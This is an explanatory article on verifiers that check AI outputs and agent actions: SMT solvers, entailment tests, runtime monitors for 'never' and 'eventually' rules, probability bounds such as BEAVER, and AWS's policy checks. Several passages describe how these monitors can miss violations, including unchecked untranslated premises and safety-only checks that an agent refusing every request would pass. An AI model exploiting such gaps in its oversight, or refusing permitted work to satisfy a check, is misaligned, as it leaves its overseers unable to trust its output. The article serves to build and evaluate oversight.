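# Verifiers that check AI reasoning against requirements, safety constraints and logical rules

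## What a verifier is and what its verdict means

A verifier checks an AI system's output against a specification and returns a verdict on whether the output meets it. The specification states the conditions the output must satisfy, called constraints, either in ordinary language ("no refunds after thirty days") or in a formal language that a program can process. The verifier may be a logic solver, a set of weighted rules, a monitor that checks a system's actions one by one, or another language model instructed to grade the output. People build verifiers because language models write answers and plans that read equally well whether they are right or wrong, and checking everything by hand is slow.

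It helps to write a verifier as a function of three inputs:

*V*(context, output, specification) = accept, reject or undecided

The context is whatever the output responds to, such as the question, the documents supplied with it, or the state of the account that an agent is about to change. A verifier needs the context because the same output can pass in one context and fail in another. For example, "You can have your money back" is correct for a purchase made last week but wrong for one made last year. A verifier also needs the verdict "undecided" because many checking procedures sometimes stop without settling the matter, and a designer who forces those cases into one of the other two verdicts is guessing. Whether a person then reviews the undecided output or the system withholds it is a separate choice.

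### What a verifier examines

The final answer is the simplest thing to check when the correct answer is already known, because the two only need to be compared. But flawed reasoning can still produce a correct answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, labelled solutions to school arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect by the final number alone, and they acknowledge that some of the solutions they labelled correct used flawed steps.

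A verifier may instead examine the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer. This can reveal an answer that doesn't follow from the steps. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide from a few premises whether platypuses are reptiles. The model wrote that nothing in the premises suggested that they were, then concluded that they were not, though its steps supported only the answer "uncertain". A verifier that compares each step with the ones before it could flag that conclusion without knowing the right answer.

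When a verifier checks an agent, which calls tools and changes things in the world, the output it checks is a proposed action or a whole plan. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and ask whether the sequence satisfies a formally stated safety property. A typical property requires actions to happen in a certain order, such as authentication before access to data. A plan can break such a rule even if each action is harmless on its own. The check can run before, during or after execution, but a check that runs afterwards can't prevent an irreversible payment. Dantas and colleagues also distinguish verification from enforcement, which is whatever the system does about a bad verdict. A "reject" verdict doesn't stop an action unless another part of the system acts on it.

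### Entailment, contradiction and satisfiability

Verifiers that use formal logic depend on one relation between statements. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are all true. Two related terms describe sets of statements. A set is satisfiable if there is at least one case in which all its members are true, and contradictory (or unsatisfiable) if there is none. Three lines are enough to show all of this:

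1. All humans are mortal.
2. Socrates is human.
3. Socrates is not mortal.

Any two of these lines can be true together. For instance, lines 1 and 3 are both true if Socrates is a god. All three cannot be true together, so the set is contradictory. Lines 1 and 2 therefore entail "Socrates is mortal", because if they were true and that conclusion were false, all three lines would be true.

The same reasoning works for any premises and any conclusion, and programs use it in practice to test entailment. *Propositional Logic*, lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives the general rule that premises *N* entail a conclusion *F* if and only if *N* together with "not *F*" is unsatisfiable. A program therefore adds the negated conclusion to the premises and searches for a case that makes them all true. If it proves that no such case exists, the conclusion follows, and if it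 finds one, that case is a counterexample that someone can inspect. The cvc5 tutorial *SMT Solver Outputs* runs the Socrates example through the solver, which returns "unsat" and lists all three lines as necessary for the contradiction.

A second test, using the conclusion itself instead of its negation, shows whether the premises rule the conclusion out or leave it open.

| Premises plus the negated conclusion | Premises plus the conclusion | Result |
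|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | The premises entail the conclusion |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | The premises contradict the conclusion |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | The premises leave the conclusion open |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | The premises contradict one another |

The bottom row can mislead, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. The premises can never all be true, so there is no case in which they are all true and the conclusion is false. If a policy contains two conflicting rules, a verifier that runs only the first test will accept any conclusion.

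### SMT solvers and proof assistants

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas with numbers and other data types can all be true together. For example, the statements "the refund is at most 50 dollars" and "the refund is over 60 dollars" contradict each other. A solver for propositional logic, which handles only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", treats them as two unrelated symbols and finds no conflict. An SMT solver finds the conflict because it interprets them within a theory of arithmetic. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), the common rulebook for such programs, lists theories of arrays, strings, bit vectors and floating-point numbers among those in regular use. It allows a solver three answers: "sat" when it has found a case that makes the formulas true, "unsat" when it has established that there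 is none, and "unknown" when the search was inconclusive. "Unknown" can mean that the solver ran out of time or memory, or that its method is incomplete for the kind of formula it received, often because the formula makes statements about "all" or "some" objects. It does not mean the solver has established that the premises leave the conclusion open.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or a language model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small trusted core checks every step against the rules of logic. The formal language can express far more than an SMT solver can usually decide, including general statements about every number or every run of a program, but somebody has to find the proof. A failed check is only weak evidence against the statement, because a true statement can have a broken proof. A successful check is very strong evidence for it, because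 the reader has to trust only the core, regardless of who wrote the proof or how. When an SMT solver prints only "unsat", the reader has to trust the whole of a large program. Some solvers, such as cvc5, can also print a proof of the result for another program to check.

### Origins

Formal verification began with hardware and software. Engineers describe a circuit or a program mathematically, write down the properties it should have, and prove that it has them. Well-known results include the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, and most large chip makers now use formal verification. SMT solvers were developed largely for it. The things being verified are already formal. Source code, for example, has an exact grammar and, with some effort, an exact meaning.

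In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI collected 8,500 arithmetic word problems and trained a language model to solve them. They sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem, labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and used the labels to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a given solution is correct. At test time the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. It is less clear what the verifier had learned. A small verifier did well at judging a large solver, and Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that it often relied on coarse signs instead of following the argument through.

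Two systems from 2023 combined language models with formal solvers. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had a language model translate a puzzle from English into formulas, a step known as autoformalization, and then passed the formulas to a solver suited to the problem. It used the SMT solver Z3 for law-school admission questions and the theorem prover Prover9 for first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"). LINC (Olausson and colleagues, 2023) also used Prover9, and took a majority vote over ten translations. Both systems answer questions, but the part that decides whether a conclusion follows can check any conclusion, including one written by another model. Translation was the weak point. GPT-4's translations were grammatical enough for the solver to run in 79.9% of cases on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, but in only 32.6% on the law-school questions.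 Newer models write better formulas, but a formula that runs can still mean something different from the original sentence.

### Logical soundness and measured reliability

One reason to believe a verdict is that the proof procedure behind it is sound, meaning that every conclusion it proves follows from the premises it received. Logicians prove soundness once, mathematically, and it then holds for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. But it applies only to the formulas the procedure receives. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the premises are true.

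Measured reliability is how often a verifier is right on cases with known answers. This is the only kind of assurance available for a trained answer-checker. It is also the only kind available for a translator combined with a solver, even if the solver is sound, because the translation starts from ordinary language, which has no exact meaning against which to prove the translation correct. Raza and Milic-Frayling concede this in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, even though their results are very good. In their system, a language model invents small concrete examples that obey or break each constraint, and Z3 tests whether the translated constraint treats them correctly. The system then returns an answer and indicates whether it is verified. On the law-school questions, with GPT-4, it marked 21.7% of cases as verified,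 and 94% of those answers were right, or 100% after errors in the dataset were corrected.

That is impressive, but 21.7% of 230 questions is about 50, and a perfect score on 50 questions is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. It is also little evidence of performance in other areas, such as insurance contracts. The evidence on checking agents' plans is even weaker. Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims in that literature and gave seven the lowest rating for certainty, because each rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

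### Counting the errors

Measuring a verifier's reliability takes more than one number, because a verifier can accept an output that violates the specification or fail to accept one that meets it. In a hypothetical example, a verifier examines 1,000 outputs, 900 of which meet the specification. An "undecided" verdict counts as a failure to accept.

| | Output meets the specification | Output does not meet it |
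|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 720 | 10 |
| Verifier does not accept | 180 | 90 |

A false acceptance is a verdict of "valid" on an output that does not meet the requirement. The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts (here 10 out of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good (720 out of 730, or 98.6%). Recall is the share of good outputs that the verifier accepts (720 out of 900, or 80%).

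Precision depends on the share of outputs that are good as well as on the verifier. If only 100 of the 1,000 outputs had been good, a verifier with the same recall and false-acceptance rate would have accepted 80 good outputs and 90 bad ones, lowering its precision to 47%. So precision measured on mostly good outputs is a poor guide to precision in a system whose outputs are mostly bad.

A verifier can achieve a low false-acceptance rate simply by rejecting most outputs. One that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero, but it is useless. Its recall is also zero, and its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). If a verifier outputs a probability, its operator can push it toward this extreme by raising the score an output needs to pass. A claim that a verifier "almost never accepts a wrong answer" therefore means little unless its recall is also reported.

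Olausson and colleagues observed this trade-off when they compared LINC with GPT-4's ordinary chain of thought on 182 FOLIO problems, each labeled true, false or uncertain. They computed precision and recall over the true and false labels. LINC had a precision of 93%, against 81% for chain of thought, but a recall of 60% against 75%. It also returned "uncertain" for 57% of the problems, against 41%. This happened because the translations tended to lose information and seldom invented any, so proofs that should have succeeded often failed because a premise was missing. Overall accuracy was 72.5% for LINC and 75.3% for chain of thought, a difference that chance could easily explain.

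## Which kinds of requirement can be checked

How reliable a verifier can be depends mostly on the kind of constraint it checks. A word counter can check "Use at most 200 words", but checking "Sound sympathetic" requires a judgement about meaning. The table sorts constraints by what is needed to check them, with examples from an assistant that handles refunds.

| Kind of constraint | Example | What decides it | What remains uncertain |
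|---|---|---|---|
| Format and wording | The reply has at most 200 words and includes the order number | A short program | Whether the program counts what the author meant (do headings count?) |
| Arithmetic | The refund is at most the price minus a 10% fee | Plain calculation if every number is known, an SMT solver if some are not | Whether the numbers are the right ones; some formulas defeat the solver |
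| Entailment from rules | The policy entitles this customer to a refund | An SMT solver or a theorem prover | Whether the formal rules mean what the policy means; whether the premises are true |
| Order of events | The agent checks the customer's identity before it opens the account | A runtime monitor that reads the log | Events missing from the log; whatever happens next |
| Meaning | The reply is polite and answers the question | A language-model judge or a person | Reasonable judges disagree |
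| Facts about the world | The parcel arrived on 3 May | A lookup in a trusted record | The record may be wrong or out of date |

A small change of wording can move a requirement from one row to another. For example, changing "reply promptly" to "reply within 24 hours" replaces a vague requirement with one that can be checked by subtracting two timestamps. But the new version is a different requirement, so someone has to decide whether it is an acceptable substitute.

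Logic helps least with checking facts about the world. A solver can work out what follows if the parcel arrived on 3 May, but it can't establish whether it did, so the verdict is only as reliable as the record it depends on. To limit this problem, the verifier in *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates simulated office tasks, derives the expected values from the source data and the actual interaction, and uses reference materials only as a cross-check.

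Most real instructions mix several kinds of constraint, and tests of coding agents now usually check different kinds in different ways. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) uses scripts to check keywords and exact values, and a judge agent that can inspect the code and run what it builds to check things such as programming style. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses fixed rules to check which files an agent changed and which modules it imported. One item can combine several rules, for example that an old module is no longer imported and its replacement is.

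A rule about order is easy to check only if the events in it are easy to identify. *ANCHOR* gives most constraints on order to a language model. Comparing the positions of two events is simple, but the verifier first has to recognise them in a long record of commands and messages, and an event such as "the agent reported the failure honestly" has no fixed form to search for.

### NSVIF

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe a verifier called NSVIF that makes this division automatically for any written instruction. They treat the task as a constraint-satisfaction problem: the instruction becomes a logical formula whose parts are individual constraints, and the output passes if it makes the formula true. Take a hypothetical instruction to write about 500 words in a positive tone and to add a disclaimer if the text names a company.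 With *L* for the length, *T* for the tone, *C* for naming a company and *D* for the disclaimer, the formula is

*L* and *T* and (if *C* then *D*)

In NSVIF, a language model extracts the constraints and writes the formula as a program for the SMT solver Z3. It then sorts the constraints into "logic" constraints, which code can decide, and "semantic" ones, such as those on tone and topic. For each logic constraint, the model writes a Python program, which NSVIF runs on the output. For each semantic constraint, it writes a short prompt that asks a model whether the output meets it. Every check returns true or false, and Z3 combines the results. If the text names a company and has no disclaimer, the formula is false, and NSVIF reports which constraint failed. If a Python program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If those fail, NSVIF asks a model whether the constraint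 holds.

NSVIF uses a solver, but evaluating the formula is a small calculation once every constraint has a truth value. The Python programs perform most of the exact checks.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 English writing tasks, each with two to ten constraints and a finished text. The text met the instruction in 391 tasks and did not in the other 429. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 in every role. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

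| Verifier | Bad texts accepted (of 429) | Good texts rejected (of 391) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language-model judge | 347 | 2 | 69.1% |
| Judge with an automatically optimised prompt | 41 | 173 | 67.1% |
| Several judges that debate | 117 | 60 | 78.9% |
| NSVIF without Python checks | 81 | 49 | 84.0% |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 94.8% |

The plain judge did even worse than its F1 suggests, since a verifier that accepted all 820 texts would have scored 64.6%. Splitting the instruction into constraints and using Z3 for the logic accounts for over half of NSVIF's lead over the plain judge, and the Python checks account for the rest. GPT-4.1 had particular trouble with word counts, which it tended to estimate.

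NSVIF made 41 errors. In all 23 false acceptances, GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checker, so a correct program checked the wrong text and approved it. That looks fixable, since ordinary software can pass on a file without a model retyping it. In the other 18 errors, NSVIF rejected a good text. Twelve of these occurred because the model misjudged a semantic constraint, four because the Python programs never worked, one because the model invented a constraint, and one because the text was again altered.

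The benchmark favours verifiers that write Python, which is a reason to discount the headline figure somewhat. Su and colleagues produced bad texts by removing one logic constraint from the instruction before GPT-4.1 wrote its answer. They labelled the logic constraints with Python programs, and read only a 10% sample for tone and topic. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a verifier can catch the violations that Python catches, and is much weaker evidence about texts whose only fault is the wrong tone.

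The method also needs a capable model. With the small GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF's F1 was 37.3%, against 66.6% for the plain judge, because it rejected about three quarters of the good texts. The model put constraints in the wrong class in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it would treat "write about technology in education" as a constraint to check with code, and then write a program that looked for the word "education". NSVIF also reads far more tokens (the word fragments that language models process). With GPT-4.1, it read about 159,000 per text, compared with about 990 for the plain judge.

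The extra resources NSVIF uses make it more accurate and also let it give a reason for its verdict. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and let it revise its answers. When NSVIF's feedback identified the broken constraint, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine answers in fewer than five rounds. When the feedback was only that the answer had failed, it did not correct three of them within 15 rounds. Nine cases is a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect.

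### "Never" and "eventually"

A monitor that checks constraints on events, unlike a verifier that checks a finished text, often has to give its verdict while the system is still running. Whether it can do so depends on the form of the requirement.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. "Safety" is a technical term here and covers any "never" rule, however trivial. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definition of liveness. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property *P* as the set of runs that obey it. Then:

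- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in *P*.

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls the beginning of a run a bad prefix if it violates a rule and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. If an agent deletes a record without approval, the log up to that moment is a bad prefix for the safety rule "never delete a record without approval". A liveness property has no bad prefixes. An unfinished run can never violate "the agent eventually closes the ticket", because the agent might still close the ticket, however long it has been open.

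During a run, a monitor can't confirm that a "never" rule holds, even if the log shows no violations so far, because the next action might break it. It can confirm some "eventually" requirements before the run ends. For example, a requirement that a ticket eventually be closed is met as soon as the ticket is closed. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) calls these requirements co-safety properties. Some other requirements can be neither confirmed nor refuted during a run.

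| Requirement | Can an unfinished run establish it? | Can an unfinished run violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a record without approval | No | Yes, at the deletion |
| The agent eventually closes the ticket | Yes, at the closing | No |
| Every request eventually gets an acknowledgement | No | No |
| Every request gets an acknowledgement within 24 hours | No | Yes, when a deadline passes |

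The third requirement is hard to check because an outstanding request may still be acknowledged, and even if none is outstanding, another may arrive. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) makes the same point about the general form "*a* is always followed by *b*": without a time limit, a monitor can only return "unknown". Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, which is usually what the person who wrote it wanted. The alternative is to wait until the sequence is complete. Dantas and colleagues judge an agent's plan as a whole, so "eventually" means "by the last action" and the check always gives a definite result.

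Monitors for unfinished runs commonly give the verdict "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) include a proof that a "true" or "false" verdict from such a monitor never changes, so an operator can act on it at once.

When parts of a requirement have the verdict "?", a monitor can't always combine the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows this with formulas that amount to the following example. Before a run starts, "the light is on at some point" and "the light is off at some point" are both undecided, but "one or the other" is certain, because the light must be on or off in the first state. "The door opens at some point" and "the light is off at some point" are also both undecided, but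 in this case "one or the other" is undecided too. No rule for combining two "?" verdicts gives the right answer in both cases. A system that checks each constraint separately and then applies "or", as NSVIF does with finished texts, would therefore miss some verdicts if it did the same with unfinished runs.

Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "The agent only reads files until the user approves a change, and the user does approve one" requires that the agent take no other action before approval (safety) and that approval eventually come (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle a designer can always separate out the safety part, whose violation a monitor could detect during a run. But checking only the safety part would be a mistake. The software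 newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so an agent that refuses every request would pass.

### What solvers cannot decide

An SMT solver can also answer "unknown" about a finished output, sometimes because the question belongs to a class that is not decidable. A class of questions is decidable if a single procedure answers every question in it correctly after finitely many steps. Propositional logic and linear arithmetic are both decidable. A formula in linear arithmetic may add unknown numbers and multiply them by constants, as in "the refund is at most 90% of the price". Two common additions make the questions undecidable.

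One is the free use of quantifiers, the words "all" and "some". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no procedure can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether it is true in all cases. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows from the premises, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. While the search is still running, nobody can be sure which is the case.

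The other is multiplication of unknown whole numbers, known as nonlinear integer arithmetic. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Even a short equation can be very hard to solve. Mathematicians found whole numbers with *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 42 only in 2019, and each of the three has 17 digits. The problem becomes decidable if the unknowns may be any real numbers, although the general procedures can be extremely slow.

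These theorems are about whole classes of formulas, and solvers settle many individual formulas in both classes. Checking a particular output is also easier than you might expect from the theorems, because the output supplies most of the values. "Quantity times unit price" is nonlinear when both are unknown, but when an invoice lists three items at 20 dollars each, it is just 3 × 20. "Every item in this order is returnable" becomes twelve separate conditions if the order has twelve items. Claims about all possible orders, such as "no combination of discounts ever takes the price below cost", are harder to check, and they are often the claims a company would most like to verify.

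### Bounding how often a model breaks a constraint

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so checking one answer reveals little about the next. A separate task is to find the probability that the model's answer to a given prompt satisfies a constraint. In principle this is a simple sum:

*P* = the total probability of all complete answers that satisfy the constraint

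The model supplies the probabilities. It writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are far too many possible answers to list.

The usual substitute is sampling. If 1,000 random answers contain no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That is often good enough, but the sample could be unlucky. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) instead computes limits that *P* must lie within.

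BEAVER is designed for prefix-closed constraints, meaning that if a text satisfies the constraint, so does every beginning of that text. Such a constraint is a safety property applied to text, since no continuation can repair a text that has broken it. One example is "contains no delete command". The constraint "is a date in the form 2024-10-15" is not prefix-closed, because the beginning "2024" fails while the full date passes. Suresh and colleagues handle this case by testing whether the text so far could still be completed into a valid date.

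The algorithm keeps a tree of the texts it has explored. It starts with the empty text, which has probability 1, and with *P* somewhere between 0 and 1. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Select the most probable unfinished text.
2. Run the model once on that text to get the probability of every possible next token, and discard each continuation that breaks the constraint.
3. Update the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished texts that satisfy the constraint. The upper bound adds the probability of all the unfinished texts, as if every one of them would turn out well.

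Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a shell command. The constraint forbids deleting files, changing permissions and opening the system's password file. On the first step, BEAVER discards forbidden opening words with a total probability of 0.10. The only finished text is an empty answer with probability 0.01, so *P* lies between 0.01 and 0.90. After ten steps, finished texts that satisfy the constraint have a total probability of 0.70, discarded texts have 0.20, and the remaining 0.10 is undecided. *P* would be 0.70 if every undecided text ended in a violation and 0.80 if none did, so the true rate must lie between these values.

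In the same example, ten random samples took 34 runs of the model and gave a lower bound of 0.448 and an upper bound of 0.93. Six of the ten samples were repeats, which do not tighten the bounds. Sampling also generates a forbidden command in full, whereas BEAVER would have dropped it at its first word.

The experiments used four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and allowed each method 100 runs of the model per prompt. On 100 mathematical word problems, the answer had to be a well-formed expression that Z3 found equivalent to the correct one. For Qwen2.5-14B, sampling gave an interval of 0.356 to 0.704 for the average probability of a correct answer, and BEAVER gave 0.395 to 0.439. Across the four models, BEAVER's intervals were six to eight times narrower than those from sampling. Suresh and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they rank the models by lower bound, because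 Qwen3-30B-A3B's interval, 0.404 to 0.426, lies entirely inside that of Qwen2.5-14B. The bounds therefore don't show which of the two is better.

BEAVER found more risky cases than sampling did. Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability that the model satisfies the constraint is below 0.9, which means the model certainly breaks it more than 10% of the time. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, BEAVER identified 67 of 100 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B, and sampling identified 15. In another test, models completed 204 pieces of Rust code after a prompt designed to encourage insecure code. For Llama 3.3 70B, BEAVER found 50 risky cases and sampling found none.

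The guarantee is narrower than "deterministic verification" may sound. Each pair of bounds applies to one prompt and one setting of the model's randomness, so anyone who rewords the prompt has to compute new bounds. The bounds also rely on the constraint checker being correct. In the code test, the checker was a program that matches known insecure patterns, so BEAVER bounded how often that program would flag the model's code. Vulnerabilities the program doesn't recognise counted as secure code.

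Length is probably the greater obstacle. The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, or two to three lines of code. In longer answers, the probability is spread over a vast number of very unlikely texts, which together can keep the bounds far apart. This happens even in a second toy example by Suresh and colleagues, where the bounds were still 0.58 and 0.91 after eight runs of the model, although no undecided text had a probability above 0.06.

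When violations are very rare, nearly all of the most probable texts are harmless, so the search needs a different order. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the model's internal activity to identify continuations that are more likely to end in harmful output, and explore those first. This gives a proven minimum for the probability of harm, even when that probability is extremely small. If the minimum is above zero, the model can produce harmful output to that prompt, but a minimum of zero doesn't rule this out. They estimate an upper limit on the probability with statistical intervals, which hold only with a stated level of confidence.

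## Checking an answer against a written policy

A company that lets a chatbot answer its customers usually already has a written specification, such as a refund policy, a benefits handbook or a set of lending rules, and needs to know whether each answer follows from it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a verifier for this called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. It has been generally available since August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for the output of language models. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explain how ARc works and report tests of it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

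Like LINC and Logic-LM, ARc uses language models to translate English into formulas and a solver to determine what follows from them. LINC translates the background rules along with each question, so nobody can correct the rules before the solver runs. ARc instead translates the written policy once, in advance, into a set of formal rules and variables called a policy model. People can inspect and correct this model before using it to check thousands of answers. While the chatbot is running, only the question and the answer need translating.

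An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented policy for a park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a flat $10 processing fee.
- Visitors may pay up to half of the final admission with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost 60 cents each and come in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
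- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A visitor over 65 asks whether a budget of $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says it is not. ARc must check whether that answer follows from the policy.

### Building the policy model

ARc first splits the policy document into short spans, because language models make more mistakes when they read long documents full of irrelevant material. A language model then picks out the statements in each span that logic can express and translates them into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers. If a formula is malformed, ARc returns it to the model with the error message, and the model tries again.

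Each variable has a name, a type and a description in English. For the park, *isLowSeason* is either true or false, and *feeAfterDiscount* is a number described as the fee after discounts but before tax. Two of the rules, in ordinary notation, are:

- if *isLowSeason*, then *admissionFee* = 0.75 × *baseFee*
- 2 × *customerCredits* ≤ *feeAfterDiscount*

The second rule limits credits to half of the fee. The English is unclear about whether the "final admission" includes tax, and in this rule the language model treated it as excluding tax. If tax had been included, this visitor could have used 20 credits instead of 15.

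After translating the spans separately, ARc has to join the results. Two spans may use different names for the same thing or the same name for different things. ARc represents the text of each variable as a list of numbers, groups variables whose lists are similar, and merges each group into one variable. It renames variables that share a name but fall into different groups. If ARc fails to merge "date of purchase" with "booking date", the solver can't combine a rule about one with a rule about the other, so it can't prove conclusions that depend on both rules. If ARc wrongly merges "booking date" with "travel date", the solver may prove conclusions that don't follow from the policy.

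A variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one of a fixed list of values. AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns against using a list when more than one value can apply. If *customerType* must be either "veteran" or "teacher", a customer who is both causes a contradiction, so the policy needs two true-or-false variables instead. Variables can't hold free text, so AWS recommends ordinary code for tasks like checking whether a password contains the right characters.

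The rules also contain no quantifiers. An and colleagues argue that policies written for people rarely need complicated uses of "all" and "some". Leaving quantifiers out removes one of the two sources of undecidability from the previous section, but the rules may still contain the other, multiplication of unknown numbers. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists timeouts on rules with exponents or irrational numbers as a limitation.

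The English descriptions matter as much as the formulas, because the language models rely on them to translate questions and answers. AWS gives the example of a variable *tenureMonths*, described only as how long an employee has worked. A model translating "I've been working here for 2 years" may then fail to convert this to 24 months, or may not use the variable at all. A better description states the unit, explains the conversion and covers new hires.

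Large documents produce a lot of material to check. From 274 pages, ARc generated 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 types.

### Finding mistakes in the policy model

Since a language model wrote the rules, somebody should review them before a company relies on them. ARc includes a linter, a program that scans for likely mistakes. It lists variables that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. Reviewers can read the rules as formulas or in stilted English that ARc produces from templates such as "if … then …". An and colleagues chose templates because a language model might misdescribe a rule.

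Because a missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one, ARc produces a "fidelity report" that breaks the source document into single statements and shows which rules and variables each statement supports. ARc also scores the policy model from 0 to 1 for how much of the document it covers and how accurately.

Reading every rule carefully is the most thorough method, but tests can expose interactions between rules that a reader won't see. In one kind of test, a person writes a question, an answer and the expected verdict, and ARc checks the answer as it would in use. A failure may mean that the policy model is wrong or that ARc mistranslated the test. In the other kind, the solver constructs a situation that the rules allow, such as an approved refund on a ticket bought 40 days ago, and the reviewer decides whether it could really happen. Nothing is translated from English in this test,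 so if the reviewer objects, the fault must be in the policy model. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which walks through a mortgage policy, recommends starting with these generated situations.

Reviewers can describe a problem in plain English and have a language model change the rules. Since June 2026, ARc can also work out on its own what changes would make a policy model pass a customer's tests (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). That saves effort, but a test that guided the changes is no longer independent evidence that the policy model is right, so a careful customer would keep some tests out of the process.

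### From an answer to a verdict

ARc translates the question and the chatbot's answer into one or more claims. Each claim has premises *P*, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion *C*. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise *totalAdmissionFund* ≥ 50 and the conclusion *isEntryAllowed*.

This translation happens too often for people to review it, so ARc instead has three language models translate the text independently. An SMT solver then compares the translations by meaning, so that "at least 50" and "not less than 50" count as the same. The confidence in a claim is the share of translations that entail "if *P* then *C*" without contradicting *P*. A translation that contradicts *P* doesn't count because it would entail "if *P* then *C*" for any *C*. If all three models agree, the confidence is 1. If one of them translates the chatbot's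 "no" as "yes", ARc has two competing claims, with confidence 2/3 and 1/3.

By default, ARc requires all three models to agree. This makes a mistake less likely, but all three can still misread a sentence in the same way.

ARc then compares each claim with the policy model *M* and returns one of seven verdicts. The table lists them in order of precedence.

| Verdict | Condition | What comes with it |
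|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | Nothing |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Two competing translations and a case where they differ |
| No translations | The models can't express the text in the policy's variables | The untranslated passages |
| Impossible | *M* entails not *P* | The conflicting rules |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* entail not *C* | The rules the answer breaks |
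| Valid | *M* and *P* entail *C* | The rules that prove the answer |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* entail neither *C* nor not *C* | One case where the answer is true and one where it is false |

The last four verdicts correspond to the four rows of the entailment test table in the first section. ARc tests for "impossible" first because premises that contradict the policy would otherwise make any answer "valid".

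An "impossible" verdict may come from a contradiction in what the customer wrote ("I'm full-time and also part-time") or from an error in the policy model. A single careless rule can cause it. For example, if the policy model contains *eligibleForParentalLeave* with no "if" condition, every employee is eligible by definition, and any question that mentions an ineligible employee produces "impossible".

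An answer with several claims gets several verdicts, and the worst one becomes the overall result. AWS ranks them, from worst to best, as ambiguous, impossible, invalid, satisfiable and valid. "No translations" isn't in that ranking, so an application that reads only the overall result may miss a statement that ARc never checked. AWS illustrates this risk with the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc may find the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the untranslated premises, so the application has to check those too.

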